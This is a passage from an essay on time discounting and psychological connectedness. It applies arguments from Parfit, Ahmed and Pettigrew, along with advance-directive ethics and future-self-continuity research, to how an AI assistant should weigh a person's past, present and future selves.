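The table starts her with 100 links and shows how many survive on average.

| Days ahead | Memory links | Trait links | Total | Total as a share of the day before |
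|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 25 | 40 | 65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 32 | 44.5 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 25.6 | 31.85 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 5.37 | 5.42 | 0.80 |

If Alice cares about each day in proportion to the links that reach it, the last column gives the rates at which she would trade well-being between consecutive days. A unit of well-being on day 2 is worth 0.68 units on day 1, and a unit on day 3 is worth 0.72 units on day 2. Alice therefore violates delay-consistency, which requires the same discount for every delay of the same length, whenever the delay begins. Ahmed proves that anyone who discounts in this way will violate it if at least two kinds of link decay at different rates, whatever weight each kind has.

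### How the assistant loses a unit

Violating delay-consistency is not yet a change of mind. As Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, points out, someone who refuses to wait a week now but would wait a week a year from now simply has preferences about two different choices. To get a loss, Ahmed adds stationarity, which means that Alice is equally patient at all times. On day 1 she discounts the delay from day 2 to day 3 as she discounted the delay from day 1 to day 2 on day 0. (Economists use the words differently. They call Ahmed's delay-consistency "stationarity" and his stationarity "invariance".)

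Suppose an assistant acts for Alice and measures her connectedness again each day. She can expect 70 units of well-being on day 2 and 100 on day 3.

- On day 0, someone offers 100 extra units on day 3 in exchange for the 70 on day 2. Seen from day 0, 100 units on day 3 are worth 71.6 on day 2, so the assistant accepts. Alice now has nothing on day 2 and 200 units on day 3.
- On day 1, someone offers 69 units on day 2 in exchange for 100 of those on day 3. Seen from day 1, 100 units on day 3 are worth only 68.5 on day 2, so the assistant accepts again. Alice ends up with 69 units on day 2 and 100 on day 3.

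She has lost one unit on day 2 and gained nothing on any other day. The weights changed because a day passed, not because her tastes changed or she learned anything new.

The loss can occur even if the assistant foresees the second offer. The next table shows what Alice would have in each case and its value on day 0, measured in day-2 units.

| Offers accepted | Day 2 | Day 3 | Worth on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
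| Neither | 70 | 100 | 141.6 |
| First only | 0 | 200 | 143.1 |
| Second only | 139 | 0 | 139.0 |
| Both | 69 | 100 | 140.6 |

The assistant can predict that it will accept the second offer on day 1 whatever it does on day 0. On day 0 it can therefore only choose between accepting both offers and accepting the second alone, and accepting both scores higher. Accepting the first and refusing the second would score higher still, but the assistant needs some way to bind itself to that refusal.

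Slower decay does not remove the problem, because the weights still have time to shift when an assistant serves someone for decades. Suppose memory links break at 20% a year and trait links at 2%. Today the assistant would give up 95 units in year 10 for 100 in year 11. When year 10 arrives, it would trade those 100 units for 90 immediately. Alice would end up with 90 units in year 10, when she could have had 95.

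### Adding continuity, or using a single rate

In Alice's case, a designer who tried to steady the weights by giving every stage a constant amount for continuity, which does not fade during an ordinary life, would make her loss larger. If continuity provides a fifth of the weight, her discount for a one-day delay is 0.77 from day 1 to day 2 and 0.82 from day 2 to day 3, a wider gap than before. The assistant would give up 81 units on day 2 for 100 on day 3, then a day later give up those 100 for 78 on day 2, and Alice would lose three units instead of one.

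The constant makes the problem worse because it acts like a link that never breaks, adding a decay rate of zero to the mixture. This would cause trouble even for a person whose ordinary links all decayed at one rate. The problem disappears only when continuity receives all the weight, which amounts to equal weighting.

If continuity were instead a condition for a stage to have any weight, the weights would stay the same, because all the stages of an ordinary life meet it. Ahmed also considers discounting each day by Alice's confidence that continuity will still hold on that day. This can satisfy delay-consistency, but it only accounts for the risk that continuity will fail. If Alice were certain to remain continuous with herself until 70, it would give her life at 70 full weight.

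A single decay rate would solve the problem. If every link had a 35% chance of breaking each day, each day's weight would be 0.65 times the weight of the day before, and a one-day delay would have the same discount whenever it began. A trade between day 2 and day 3 that looked bad on day 0 would still look bad on day 1. Economists call discounting at a constant rate exponential discounting. Pettigrew proves that, given stationarity, no other kind of discounting satisfies delay-consistency.

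A defender of Parfit could say that people do not know how fast their different links decay, and may reasonably assume one overall rate. Ahmed answers that a standard of rationality should also apply to people who do know, and that knowing traits usually outlast everyday memories is enough. This defence is even weaker for an assistant, which has to estimate the links to set the weights.

The assistant's designers could tell it to use one average rate however much the person changes. This would stop the losing trades, but the weights would depend only on how much time had passed. Someone who changed completely in five years would get the same weights as someone who hardly changed, although the proposal was meant to distinguish them. A single rate also doesn't guarantee good treatment. Callender notes that an exponential discounter never departs from its earlier plans but can have any other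 failing. An assistant that halved the weight of each successive year would be safe from Ahmed's trades, but when Maria was 50, it would give her life at 70 about a millionth of the weight of her present.

### Letting patience change with age

Stationarity is the other assumption a defender could give up. Ahmed describes an agent who becomes more patient as she gets older, just fast enough to prevent her from reversing a trade. When she is *t* days past some starting date, she multiplies value by (1 + t + T₁) / (1 + t + T₂) for a delay from T₁ to T₂ days ahead. At the start, waiting from day 1 to day 2 reduces the value by a third, and waiting from day 8 to day 9 reduces it by a tenth. A week later, day 8 is tomorrow, and waiting until day 9 still reduces the value by a tenth.

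Ahmed objects that nothing in this formula refers to connectedness. He also asks why having lived longer should give Alice a reason to be more patient.

Pettigrew replies that connectedness can give her such a reason. Suppose 1 March is an ordinary day that she has mostly forgotten by the next morning, and her first child is born on 1 September. She is more strongly connected to her next-day self on 1 September than on 1 March, so she can reasonably discount the next day less in September. Rationality therefore does not require stationarity.

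This is convincing, but it does not protect Alice from losses. Her patience would have to rise in exactly the right way, and important days do not come at the times this would require. Pettigrew accepts this and repairs Ahmed's argument. He replaces the premise that everyone must satisfy stationarity with the claim that some people who discount by connectedness will satisfy it, because their days are much alike. The conclusion is then only that some discounting of this kind is irrational. That is enough to concern the designer of an assistant, since many people have long periods of routine.

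The reversal happens in routine periods because new memories replace old ones. If Alice formed no new memories after day 0, she would have 25 memory links and 40 trait links left on day 1. Her discount from day 2 to day 3 would still be 0.72, and the assistant would refuse the second offer. But counting only the links that go back to day 0 is the same as keeping day 0 as the reference stage. Ahmed's formula for growing patience also fixes each date's weight, since the day *d* days after the start always counts in proportion to 1 / (1 + d). So making an assistant's patience grow in the way that blocks every reversal means fixing the relative weights of all future dates in advance.

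### Whether being exploitable is irrational

Pettigrew agrees that Alice can lose in this way but denies that this makes her irrational. He gives the example of someone whose friend has spare tickets for two musicals on the same evening, *Hamilton* and *In the Heights*. In the morning she prefers *Hamilton* and pays a little for that ticket, though the other is free. In the afternoon she changes her mind and pays a little to switch, so she has paid twice to end up with a ticket she could have had for free. If being open to such losses made a person irrational, it would be irrational ever to change one's mind, and Pettigrew's own method would often be irrational too, since its weights also shift.

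He points out that the person has no reason to expect this pair of offers. Having preferences that would lead to a bad result if the offers came is not itself a bad result. If she had preferred *In the Heights* all along, she would have avoided paying twice. But if her friend had offered one choice in the morning and no chance to switch, that preference would have led her to a musical she liked less at the time.

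Philosophers make a similar argument about beliefs, known as a Dutch book argument. Suppose someone is 90% confident that Andi is under five feet tall but only 40% confident that Andi is under six feet. They will pay £9 for a bet that returns £10 if Andi is under five feet, and will accept £4 for a bet on which they must pay out £10 if Andi is under six feet. They lose at least £5 whatever Andi's height. Pettigrew thinks that a person should avoid such beliefs, but for the further reason that some other set of beliefs is certain to do better when averaged over all the bets they might face. That average requires a single standard for what counts as a good outcome. The theatregoer has one standard in the morning and another in the afternoon, so Pettigrew concludes that no similar argument applies to her.

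This is a good defence of people whose values change. *Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski 2025) distinguishes structural requirements, which demand that a person's attitudes fit together, from substantive ones, which demand that they respond to good reasons. Ahmed's argument is structural, and Pettigrew can reply that Alice's attitudes need to fit together only at any one time. Callender likewise thinks that discounting which violates delay-consistency is often rational. He mentions people in rural Nigeria who reversed earlier choices about when to receive money after their incomes fell unexpectedly, and says that changing one's mind after such a shock may be perfectly rational.

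The defence works less well for an assistant. Its designers need only decide whether they want it to waste a person's resources, regardless of whether it is irrational. It is also less reassuring that the offers are unlikely, because the assistant may apply one rule to thousands of transactions, and a seller who knew or worked out the rule could design offers to exploit it.

Ahmed's case also differs from the theatregoer's because the theatregoer came to want something else, whereas Alice values well-being on each day exactly as before and loses well-being on day 2. If Alice herself cares less about days the further away they are, a deputy that copies her concern can claim to be following her. An assistant that derives the weights from her memories and traits cannot, because the reversal may come entirely from its formula.

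### Fixing the reference stage

An assistant can avoid reversals by always measuring from the same stage of the person. If Alice's assistant keeps measuring from day 0, then on day 1 it still treats 100 units on day 3 as worth 71.6 units on day 2, so it refuses the offer of 69. Any other fixed set of weights, such as equal weights, also prevents the reversal.

People find this kind of consistency hard because they have to act on today's concerns, whatever they decided yesterday. Designers can write the reference stage into an assistant's instructions and prevent the assistant from changing them. This gives it the binding commitment that Alice lacked on day 0.

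The drawback depends on what the assistant adds up. If it adds up welfare, the drawback is fairly small. By day 10 almost all the surviving links to day 0 are traits, so the assistant discounts each further day by a factor of about 0.80. If it measured from the present, the factor for the next day would be 0.65. The fixed stage therefore makes the assistant more patient over time, although its patience comes from links to a day that no longer has any special importance.

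If the assistant adds up what Alice wants by the standards of each stage, she loses much more. On day 10, her day 0 standards have a weight of 1 and her present standards have a weight of 0.054, so the old standards count more than eighteen times as much. The same happens to Ines at 60 if her assistant still measures connectedness from age 30. Her present standards count less as her connection to her old self weakens, and no new value she acquires can change the weights.

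Favouring a fixed stage of a person's life can also be arbitrary, even if it exposes no one to loss. Podgorski imagines a man called Garfield who would rather have a painful operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday. Garfield feels this way about all Mondays, past and future, so his preference never reverses as time passes and Ahmed's trades would not leave him worse off. Something still seems wrong with his attitude. An assistant that favours whatever Ines valued in the year she installed it may be as consistent as Garfield and need as much justification for its preference.

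Designers could compromise by moving the reference stage every ten years. The weights would stay the same between moves, so the assistant could lose only through a combination of trades made before and after a move. This would reduce losses but not eliminate them, and Ines might have to wait nine years after she changes for the assistant to adjust.

A narrower commitment would have the assistant record its trades and refuse any new one that would leave the person with less at some time, and no more at any other, than they had before an earlier trade. It would refuse the offer of 69 because Alice had 70 units on day 2 before the assistant began trading. Otherwise, it could keep measuring from the present.

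The check works when everyone agrees on what counts as less, as they do about units of well-being on a given day. It is harder to apply when the person's values have changed. Suppose the assistant has paid to restore Ines's house, but at 45 she no longer wants to live there and wants to sell it. The sale may leave her with less money than if the assistant had never restored the house, but refusing to sell would not recover the cost. The assistant should therefore use the check to block reversals that come from its own changing weights, and let Ines override the check when she has changed her mind.

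## How much say past selves should have

Letting people override their assistant when they change their minds is harder to defend if they had told it to ignore such a change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a different Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to disregard this and order her some fast food.

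If the assistant always follows the latest instruction, a first instruction about how to handle later requests is pointless. Always following the first instruction can lead to what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. In their example, developers train a therapy chatbot on the preferences that a user, Charlie, has at the start. If Charlie approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

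A graded target offers a compromise by weighting Alice's past standards by her connectedness to her earlier self. Suppose refusing to order the food scores +6 by the standards she held when she gave the instruction and −5 by her standards now, and ordering it scores 0 by both. After a month, her connectedness might be 0.95, so refusing scores 5.7 − 5, or +0.7, and the assistant refuses. After fifteen years it might be 0.5, so refusing scores 3 − 5, or −2, and the assistant orders the food. It seems reasonable for an instruction from a distant period of her life to count for less.

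But in the first month the weight hardly changes, and the sum leaves out the reason for Alice's request. Her −5 could come from a passing craving or from a considered view that the diet is making her miserable. The assistant has more reason to refuse in the first case, but the total is the same in both.

### Promises to an earlier self

Parfit argued in 1973 that old commitments may weaken as connectedness weakens, and he later argued that concern for one's future may weaken in the same way. If someone has few psychological links to the person he was when he made a promise, it becomes more plausible that the promise no longer binds him. This doesn't necessarily follow, because people may inherit their parents' commitments, and later selves could likewise inherit the commitments of earlier ones.

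Weak connectedness can have the opposite effect when the person who has changed is the one who received the promise. An example is the Russian socialist who signed a document that would give his estates to the peasants and could be revoked only with his wife's consent. She promised him that she would never consent, and he asked her to think of him as no longer existing if he lost his ideals.

Parfit compares this with someone who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs for them. The friend can refuse without thinking about earlier and later selves, because addiction clouds judgement. Most people think that someone whose judgement is clear can always release others from their promises to him. So if the Russian is thinking clearly when he asks for the land back, his wife has to think she made the promise to somebody else, the young man he used to be, in order to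 believe that he can't release her from it.

A graded target cannot reproduce the wife's reasoning. As the Russian's ideals fade, his younger self gets less weight in the sum, so an assistant in her position would become more willing to give in to the older man just as she came to feel that nobody could release her from her promise. But her reasoning has a weakness, because if her husband is now almost another person, that person never agreed to give up the land. Parfit says it may seem to her that she has obligations to two different people.

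Alice's instruction resembles the wife's promise only if someone has promised Alice something. If her assistant is a tool, like an alarm clock, the instruction is a resolution she has made to herself, and she can drop it when she no longer sees the point. She has less freedom to drop it if the company behind the assistant has promised to hold her to it, or if other people depend on it, as the peasants who stand to lose a great deal of land do in the Russian's case. Alice's diet mainly affects her.

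If Alice asks for fast food a month later, her case is closer to the cigarettes, and the assistant has to tell temptation from a real change of mind. Pettigrew gives two examples of how similar these can look. Bill has been an atheist all his adult life and has always valued facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Brenda, another atheist, visits the Vatican, where Michelangelo's *Pietà* moves her so deeply that she returns every day and comes to believe in God. On the way home she is fatally injured in a car accident, and she too asks for a priest.

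Pettigrew thinks Bill should not call the priest because, like the person who takes one more chocolate, he still holds his old values. Brenda may call the priest because her values have changed. Both make the same request and have kept nearly all their memories and habits. An assistant would have to look at how each came to want a priest, which a total count of psychological links does not show.

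### Debts to past selves

Some philosophers think past values should have no weight. Richard Brandt found it strange that anyone would decide what to do partly based on what they wanted ten years ago. People do lose interest in experiences once they are over. *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?* (Callender, 2022) mentions the relief of knowing that a headache is past. But a past wish, unlike a past headache, can be about something that has not happened yet, such as what Maria will do with her savings.

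Pettigrew argues against Brandt with the example of Blandine. For years she wanted above all to play in a band, and she practised and studied when she would have liked to be with her friends. Two weeks ago she lost this ambition and became committed to physics. Now, on the same day, some friends ask her to join their band and a university offers her a place to study physics.

Pettigrew compares her with Roshni, whose grandmother did hard manual work to pay for Roshni's mother's schooling, and later gave up painting and country walks to teach Roshni. Her grandmother, who has just died, wanted her to go to university but never said so. Roshni leans slightly against going. Pettigrew thinks it is permissible for her to let her grandmother's wish change her decision, and that she may even have a duty to give it some weight.

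Pettigrew's Beneficiary Principle extends this duty to the selves within one life. A present self that has justly benefited from certain kinds of sacrifice by past selves has a duty to give their preferences some weight. A greater sacrifice calls for more weight and creates a stronger duty. The duty is weaker if the person did not seek the benefit and could not have given it up. One might object that Roshni's grandmother valued education until she died, whereas Blandine abandoned music. Pettigrew replies that if a person is a group of selves, Blandine's past selves also ceased to exist still holding their values.

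Pettigrew counts sacrifice as a connection between selves, but it is not a direct psychological link in Parfit's sense. Some of the work that benefited Roshni happened before she was born, so she cannot remember it. The past self who sacrificed most may therefore not be the one most psychologically connected to the present self.

Suppose Blandine, now 45, could teach evening music classes and has no preference either way. Teaching scores +10 by her standards at 15, when she gave up her evenings to practise, and −5 by her standards at 25, when she travelled and spent everything she earned. If we weight these stages by how connected she is to them now, at 0.2 and 0.6, teaching scores 2 − 3, or −1, and she declines. If we weight them by how much she sacrificed at each age, at 0.3 and 0, teaching scores +3 and she accepts.

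The Beneficiary Principle also supports old instructions less than it first appears to. Pettigrew counts an act as a sacrifice only if the person does not expect repayment and would not receive it even if their intentions succeeded. This rules out what he calls moral blackmail, where someone does favours to create an obligation. If Roshni's grandmother taught her so that Roshni would go to university, the teaching was an investment, and the principle gives Roshni no duty to consider her grandmother's wish.

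This is a problem for Pettigrew's own example. He first describes the young Blandine as making sacrifices for her music, but to apply the principle he has to imagine that she wanted to leave her older self in a good position to choose. Maria at 30 saved specifically to buy land, so on this definition she was investing too. People who attach instructions to their savings usually want something in return, so the principle mostly favours past selves who gave no instructions.

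Pettigrew offers another reason to consider past selves that does not depend on sacrifice. He imagines a group of captives who take turns making all the decisions. Whoever is in charge should take the others' preferences into account, even if the others have done nothing for them. The analogy is more persuasive for future selves than for past ones, because past selves have already had their turn.

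Even if Blandine has a duty to her past selves, her assistant may have no right to enforce it. Robert Nozick objected to similar principles by arguing that nobody may throw books into people's houses and then demand payment. Part of Pettigrew's reply is that a duty can exist even when others should not enforce it. Blandine's assistant could remind her of what she gave up for music, but this reply would not entitle it to turn down the physics place.

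### Advance directives in dementia

Doctors already face conflicts between a patient's earlier instructions and present interests. An advance directive is an instruction about medical care that a person leaves in case they lose the capacity to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a woman who strongly identifies with her intellect and does not want doctors to prolong her life if she develops dementia. Once she has dementia, she no longer cares about her intellect but enjoys gardening and listening to music.

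The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that the woman's earlier wishes should prevail. He relied on precedent autonomy, the idea that others respect a person's autonomy by carrying out a decision she made in anticipation of her present condition. Dworkin thought her earlier wishes took priority only if she had lost the capacity for autonomy altogether, which he understood as the ability to act from genuine preferences, convictions or a sense of self. He did not think losing the ability to make complicated medical decisions was enough.

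The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in her 1995 essay *Dworkin on Dementia* that people often know too little about life with dementia when they write a directive, and that the patient's present experience should count for more than Dworkin allowed. Other critics of directives point out that treatment can affect only the patient's present and future. This is a strong argument about welfare, since doctors cannot make the woman's earlier life more comfortable. It is weaker against Dworkin's claim about authority, because she meant her decision to govern this later period.

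The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska defends a different threshold. She thinks that as long as a patient can value things, the patient's present interests should guide her care, and others should help her act on her values. For example, someone with moderate Alzheimer's disease may no longer value independence but still value her family, even if she is too confused to act on this without help.

Low connectedness seems to count against Dworkin, because the patient has few psychological connections to the woman who wrote the directive. Buccafurni (2004), in *Advance Directives and the Problem of Personal Identity*, argues that if identity depends on psychological continuity, a person with dementia may not be the person who wrote the directive, and following it would violate the present person's autonomy. But continuity can survive Alzheimer's, as Steuwer pointed out. On Parfit's account, the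 woman could therefore still be the same person, and the weaker connections would at most reduce the directive's authority. Dresser's main argument doesn't depend on connectedness, because a patient can enjoy music no matter how little she remembers.

A defender of Dworkin could instead argue that low connectedness keeps the woman's earlier instructions binding, as in the Russian's case. She might have asked her doctors to think of her as gone once her intellect failed. If they accept this, nobody is left who can release them from her instructions. But the more they think of the patient as someone else, the harder it is to justify letting her die because of another person's wishes.

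Dworkin and Jaworska both decide the matter by what the patient can still do, not by measuring connectedness, though they disagree about which abilities matter. Under either view, a directive could not overrule a person who can still make the decision herself, as Alice presumably can.

### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

Some psychiatric patients leave instructions closer to Alice's. In a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, a person agrees to compulsory treatment during a future crisis, even if they refuse it at the time. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a 2022 study from Germany, the patient and a member of the treatment team both sign the document, and the patient cannot revoke it in the circumstances it was written for.

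The Netherlands has had rules for these directives since 2008. Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025) describe several safeguards in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*. Someone must assess the patient's decision-making capacity when the patient writes the directive, which Dutch law does not require for other advance directives. The directive must specify when treatment should begin, what care the patient wants, how long compulsory treatment may last, how long the directive remains valid, and whom to contact. Before treatment, an independent psychiatrist must review the case and a judge must authorise it.

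The rules differ in other countries. Gloeckler and colleagues report that Swiss clinicians can override a psychiatric directive when treating the patient under involuntary commitment, while German law makes refusals of psychiatric treatment as binding as other medical refusals. Germany has no explicit rules for self-binding directives.

*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, a 2023 interview study, reports that few people in the Netherlands complete self-binding directives and that clinicians rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one. The study attributes this to practical barriers, so low use does not show that patients reject the idea.

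Connectedness does not explain why a directive requesting treatment during a manic episode should bind the person who wrote it. Someone in a manic episode may remember nearly all of their life and keep most of their beliefs. The case for treating them is that their judgement is impaired and they may be acting against their deeply held values.

It can be hard to tell whether someone's judgement is impaired, especially when a directive calls for early treatment. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, a 2021 study of UK patients, identifies this as the main concern about such directives. The problem is greater for contracts meant to protect people with addictions from their cravings. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, published in 2020, notes that people usually intend these contracts to apply when the patient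 is probably still legally competent. Alice is in a similar position if a craving makes her want fast food.

### When an old instruction should bind an assistant

An assistant needs less justification than a psychiatrist because it does not have to force Alice to do anything. If it declines to order a burger, she can buy one herself, just as a smoker can buy cigarettes when a friend withholds them. This difference disappears if the assistant controls her money and all her deliveries, because refusing to help would then amount to stopping her.

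The assistant should also have good evidence that Alice wanted the instruction to survive a change of mind. She explicitly told it to refuse later requests; just asking for help with eating better would not have been enough. She should have been thinking clearly when she said this and had a reasonable idea of what she was giving up.

The instruction should specify when it applies, as Dutch directives do, and Alice's disagreement alone should not trigger it. If the assistant treated every request for a burger as evidence of a craving, she could never persuade it that she had reconsidered. Suppose she told it to refuse fast food after ten at night and ask her again in the morning. It could refuse at eleven, but if she asked at noon and explained that the diet was making her miserable, it should place the order.

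How much say a past self has should also depend on the possible harm. If the assistant mistakes a considered decision for a craving, Alice goes without a burger until morning. If she had once told it not to pay for an operation, the same mistake could kill her, so it should follow her present decision unless someone qualified has found that she cannot make one.

After many years, the assistant should check whether the reason for the instruction still holds. The instruction may have lost its purpose if Alice has recovered from her health problems, even if she clearly remembers giving it. It still has a purpose if she has forgotten it but has the same illness and wants to avoid making it worse. Parfit notes that old men can be closer to who they were as children than to who they were in their youth, so how much time has passed is not a reliable guide.

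## How connected people feel to their future selves and how much they change

An assistant could ask Maria at 50 how connected she will be to herself at 70. Psychologists have asked thousands of people versions of this question, mostly to learn why some save for old age and others do not. They measure future self-continuity, which is how similar or close people feel to their future selves. In some studies, people rate the similarity from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). In others, they pick the pair of circles whose overlap best shows how much they will have in common with their future self.

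Such a rating is partly a forecast, because most of the links between Maria at 50 and Maria at 70 do not exist yet. At 50, she has to guess what she will still remember, believe and care about at 70.

### Expected change and patience

In *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice* (2010), Bartels and Rips tested whether people are less patient when they expect to change. They asked 39 undergraduates to rate their connectedness to their future selves at six points between one and forty years ahead. The students also named sums of money they would find equally attractive at different dates. A student who was indifferent between $180 in one year and $240 in five years was discounting future money by about 7% a year.

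Bartels and Rips found that students tended to be less patient over periods in which they expected a larger drop in connectedness to their future selves. They calculated the correlation between expected drop and patience for each student, and the median was −0.65, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship.

An earlier study by Shane Frederick compared different people at the same delay and found almost no relationship between how much they expected to stay the same over twenty years and how patient they were. When Bartels and Rips analysed their own data this way, the correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.34, and only one was significant. They suggest that people use the scale differently, so one person's 60 may mean the same as another's 80. Maria's ratings may therefore help an assistant compare two periods of her own future, but they are a poor guide to whether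 she is more connected to her future self than Fernando is to his.

Comparing periods within one person's future has a weakness too. Connectedness drops quickly at first and then more slowly, and people's yearly discounting follows a similar pattern. Bartels and Rips acknowledge that anything else that follows this pattern, such as how long a period feels, would probably correlate with discounting.

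They repeated the study with 28 students, using circles and adding a choice about good days at work, which nobody can save or invest. The correlations were weaker, between −0.36 and −0.45. In a follow-up where every period lasted seven years, the correlation was −0.34. The follow-up also asked students how connected two of their future selves would be to each other, such as those 14 and 21 years away. These answers were not significantly related to patience, perhaps because the question is hard. An assistant that used every stage of Ines's life as a reference stage would need many such answers.

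### Choosing for people whose lives change

To separate the effect of change from the effect of time, Bartels and Rips wrote stories about six 20-year-olds. Each character would go through one large change after 10, 20 or 30 years, such as a religious conversion or a return home after being kidnapped. Their other changes were small, such as taking up rice dishes. Participants rated how connected the characters would remain to their present selves. Then, answering as the character, they chose between smaller early payments and larger later ones.

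Participants were less patient over periods that contained a large change. But they might also have doubted that a character returning from a war zone would receive the later payment or want it. Bartels and Rips therefore ran another version with events that an earlier group had judged unlikely to affect either. Its large changes included discovering that one was adopted and receiving a cancer diagnosis that turned out to be wrong. In two further versions, participants decided when the characters would take extra days off or work extra days.

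| What participants scheduled | Participants analysed | Drop in connectedness, large / small change | Patience score, large / small change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 36 | 35 / 8 | 2.86 / 3.18 |
| Payments, with events matched for effect on money | 52 | 21 / 10 | 2.96 / 3.11 |
| Extra days off | 42 | 23 / 12 | 2.53 / 2.74 |
| Extra workdays | 36 | 23 / 12 | 2.63 / 2.52 |

The patience score runs from 1 to 4 for payments and from 1 to 5 for days. The difference of 0.32 in the first row is equivalent to choosing the later payment about one more time in every three sets of three choices. In the second row, it is about one more time in every seven sets. The difference in the last row is in the opposite direction, as the theory predicts, because people should prefer to leave burdens to a self they are less connected to. That difference was too small to be significant by itself.

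Scheduling payments for somebody else resembles an assistant's job, and Bartels and Rips compare it to the work of an investment adviser. However, they told participants to choose as if they were the character, as a deputy would. People might choose this way and still want their own adviser to give their later years full weight.

### Changing how stable people believe they are

In *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, Bartels and Urminsky (2011) tried to change what 141 students believed about their own futures, a week or two before the students graduated. Some read that graduating changes a person's core identity, while others read that identity is fixed by the end of adolescence. All of them then made choices between a $120 gift certificate in a week and one worth between $120 and $240 in a year, knowing that a lottery might make one of their choices real. Those who had read that they would change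 wanted $67 extra on average to wait, compared with $51 in the other group. Which text they read explained about 4% of the variation in patience.

Reading about change might also make people unsure what they will want in a year. Bartels and Urminsky tested this with 118 young adults, letting some wait until the certificate became usable before choosing a shop. This option made people more patient, but the passage about identity had a similar effect with or without it, so uncertainty about future tastes does not explain that effect.

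In another experiment, all 97 participants got the same information, but some judged whether they could think of two reasons why their identity would stay stable over the next year, and others whether they could think of ten. Thinking of ten reasons sounds hard, and people may take the difficulty as a sign that they are less stable. The ten-reason group felt slightly less connected to their future selves, at 4.29 on a six-point scale compared with 4.71. They treated $100 in a year as worth about $48 today, compared with about $65 for the two-reason group. When Bartels and Urminsky repeated this online with 71 adults, the difference was clear for a one-year delay but not a one-month delay.

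The researchers also measured students' felt continuity without trying to change it. Three weeks later, 57 of those students chose between earlier and later gift cards. The correlation between felt continuity and patience was 0.29, so felt continuity accounted for about 8% of the differences in patience.

These experiments are good evidence that felt continuity affects how people discount, but they do not show how much anyone should discount. Bartels and Urminsky call their claims "strictly descriptive" and say that whether low connectedness could justify impatience depends on how accurate a person's beliefs about it are. Even if those beliefs are accurate, justifying impatience also requires Parfit's argument that a weaker relation may matter less.

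Their results also show that people's beliefs about how much they will change can easily differ from how much they will actually change. One group of students wanted $16 more to wait, but nothing about the students' actual futures explained the difference. Having to think of ten reasons instead of two does not reduce the number of memories and values that will last the year. If an assistant based its weights on felt continuity, a question it happened to ask Maria could lower the weight it gives to her old age.

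How much Maria saves is no safer a guide to her connectedness. People differ in patience mostly for other reasons, and Bartels and Rips mention inflation, appetites and doubts about whether a promised reward will arrive. Maria might save little because she expects to inherit a house.

### Savings and pictures of an older self

Hal Hershfield, a psychologist who published some early work as Ersner-Hershfield, studied people's actual savings. As Bartels and Urminsky report, he and his colleagues found in 2009 that people who felt more similar to themselves in ten years had built up more assets. Among about 150 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area, the correlation was 0.34, falling to 0.23 after the researchers adjusted for age. This does not show that feeling similar makes people save, since someone who expects to be comfortable in ten years may find that future self easier to identify with.

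The same group asked 65 students to choose circles twice, at least a week apart. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.66, which is respectable for a psychological questionnaire. But many students must have changed their answers, and a rise from 0.4 to 0.5 in the weight on Maria's later self is enough to change the graded decision about her fund.

UCLA Anderson Review describes a much larger analysis that Hershfield, Craig Brimhall and Susan Kerbel published in 2025. In a nationally representative survey, 6,394 US adults rated how connected they felt to the people they would be in five years. The average was 68 out of 100, but the most common answer was 100. People who felt more connected had more savings, though the relationship was only about a quarter as large after the researchers controlled for age, income, education, financial knowledge and similar factors. Feeling connected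 had no significant correlation with a tendency to plan. UCLA Anderson Review suggests that people who feel connected may save out of habit and so have less need to plan.

Hershfield has also tried to strengthen felt continuity. In 2011, he and his colleagues used virtual reality to show people a digitally aged version of their own face. These people put roughly twice as much of an imaginary $1,000 into retirement savings as people who saw their present face. In 2024, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested a chatbot called Future You, which plays the user at age 60, with an invented life history and an aged photograph. In a trial with 344 people, a short conversation with it increased felt continuity and reduced anxiety.

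The chatbot's life history is fiction, so users who feel closer to their future selves after talking to it have not learned how much they will change. The conversation might still create some real connectedness later, for example if a user makes a plan while talking to the chatbot and then carries it out. A rating taken right after the conversation cannot distinguish feeling closer from this later connectedness.

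Most of this research comes from the United States. Researchers in China reported in 2024 that greater felt continuity was associated with less discounting there too. In rural Kenya, women saved more after an exercise in picturing different paths their lives could take. Neither finding shows that a rating of 70 means the same thing in different cultures.

### Giving to others instead

Parfit wrote that his view of identity made him care less about the rest of his own life and more about the lives of others. In *Selfless giving*, Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols (2013) tested whether other people respond the same way. They offered 125 adults online a chance to win $6, to be paid in either a week or a year, and asked how much they would give to the charity Save the Children. When the money was due in a year, people who felt less connected to their future selves gave more, with a correlation of −0.26.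 There was no such relationship when it was due in a week, by which time people would hardly have changed.

The researchers then manipulated felt continuity in two experiments, one with 155 adults and one with 140 students. In both, participants led to expect that they would change gave away more of the money due in a year, but the manipulation made no significant difference to how much they gave of the money due in a week. The students also made 32 choices between a payment tomorrow and one in a year. Those led to expect change chose the later payment 18 times on average, compared with almost 22 times for the others. Students who chose the later payment less often tended to give away more of next year's money, which fits the idea that they cared less about who they would be by then.

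In a final study, participants divided $155 between one of their future selves and someone they knew now. They gave the acquaintance more in the choices where people tended to feel closer to the acquaintance than to the future self. Averaged over all 68 participants, the correlation across choices was 0.71. Within individuals it was much weaker, with a median of 0.10 in one group and 0.34 in the other. Felt closeness therefore predicts how people choose on average far better than it predicts the choices of a single person, such as the one an assistant serves.

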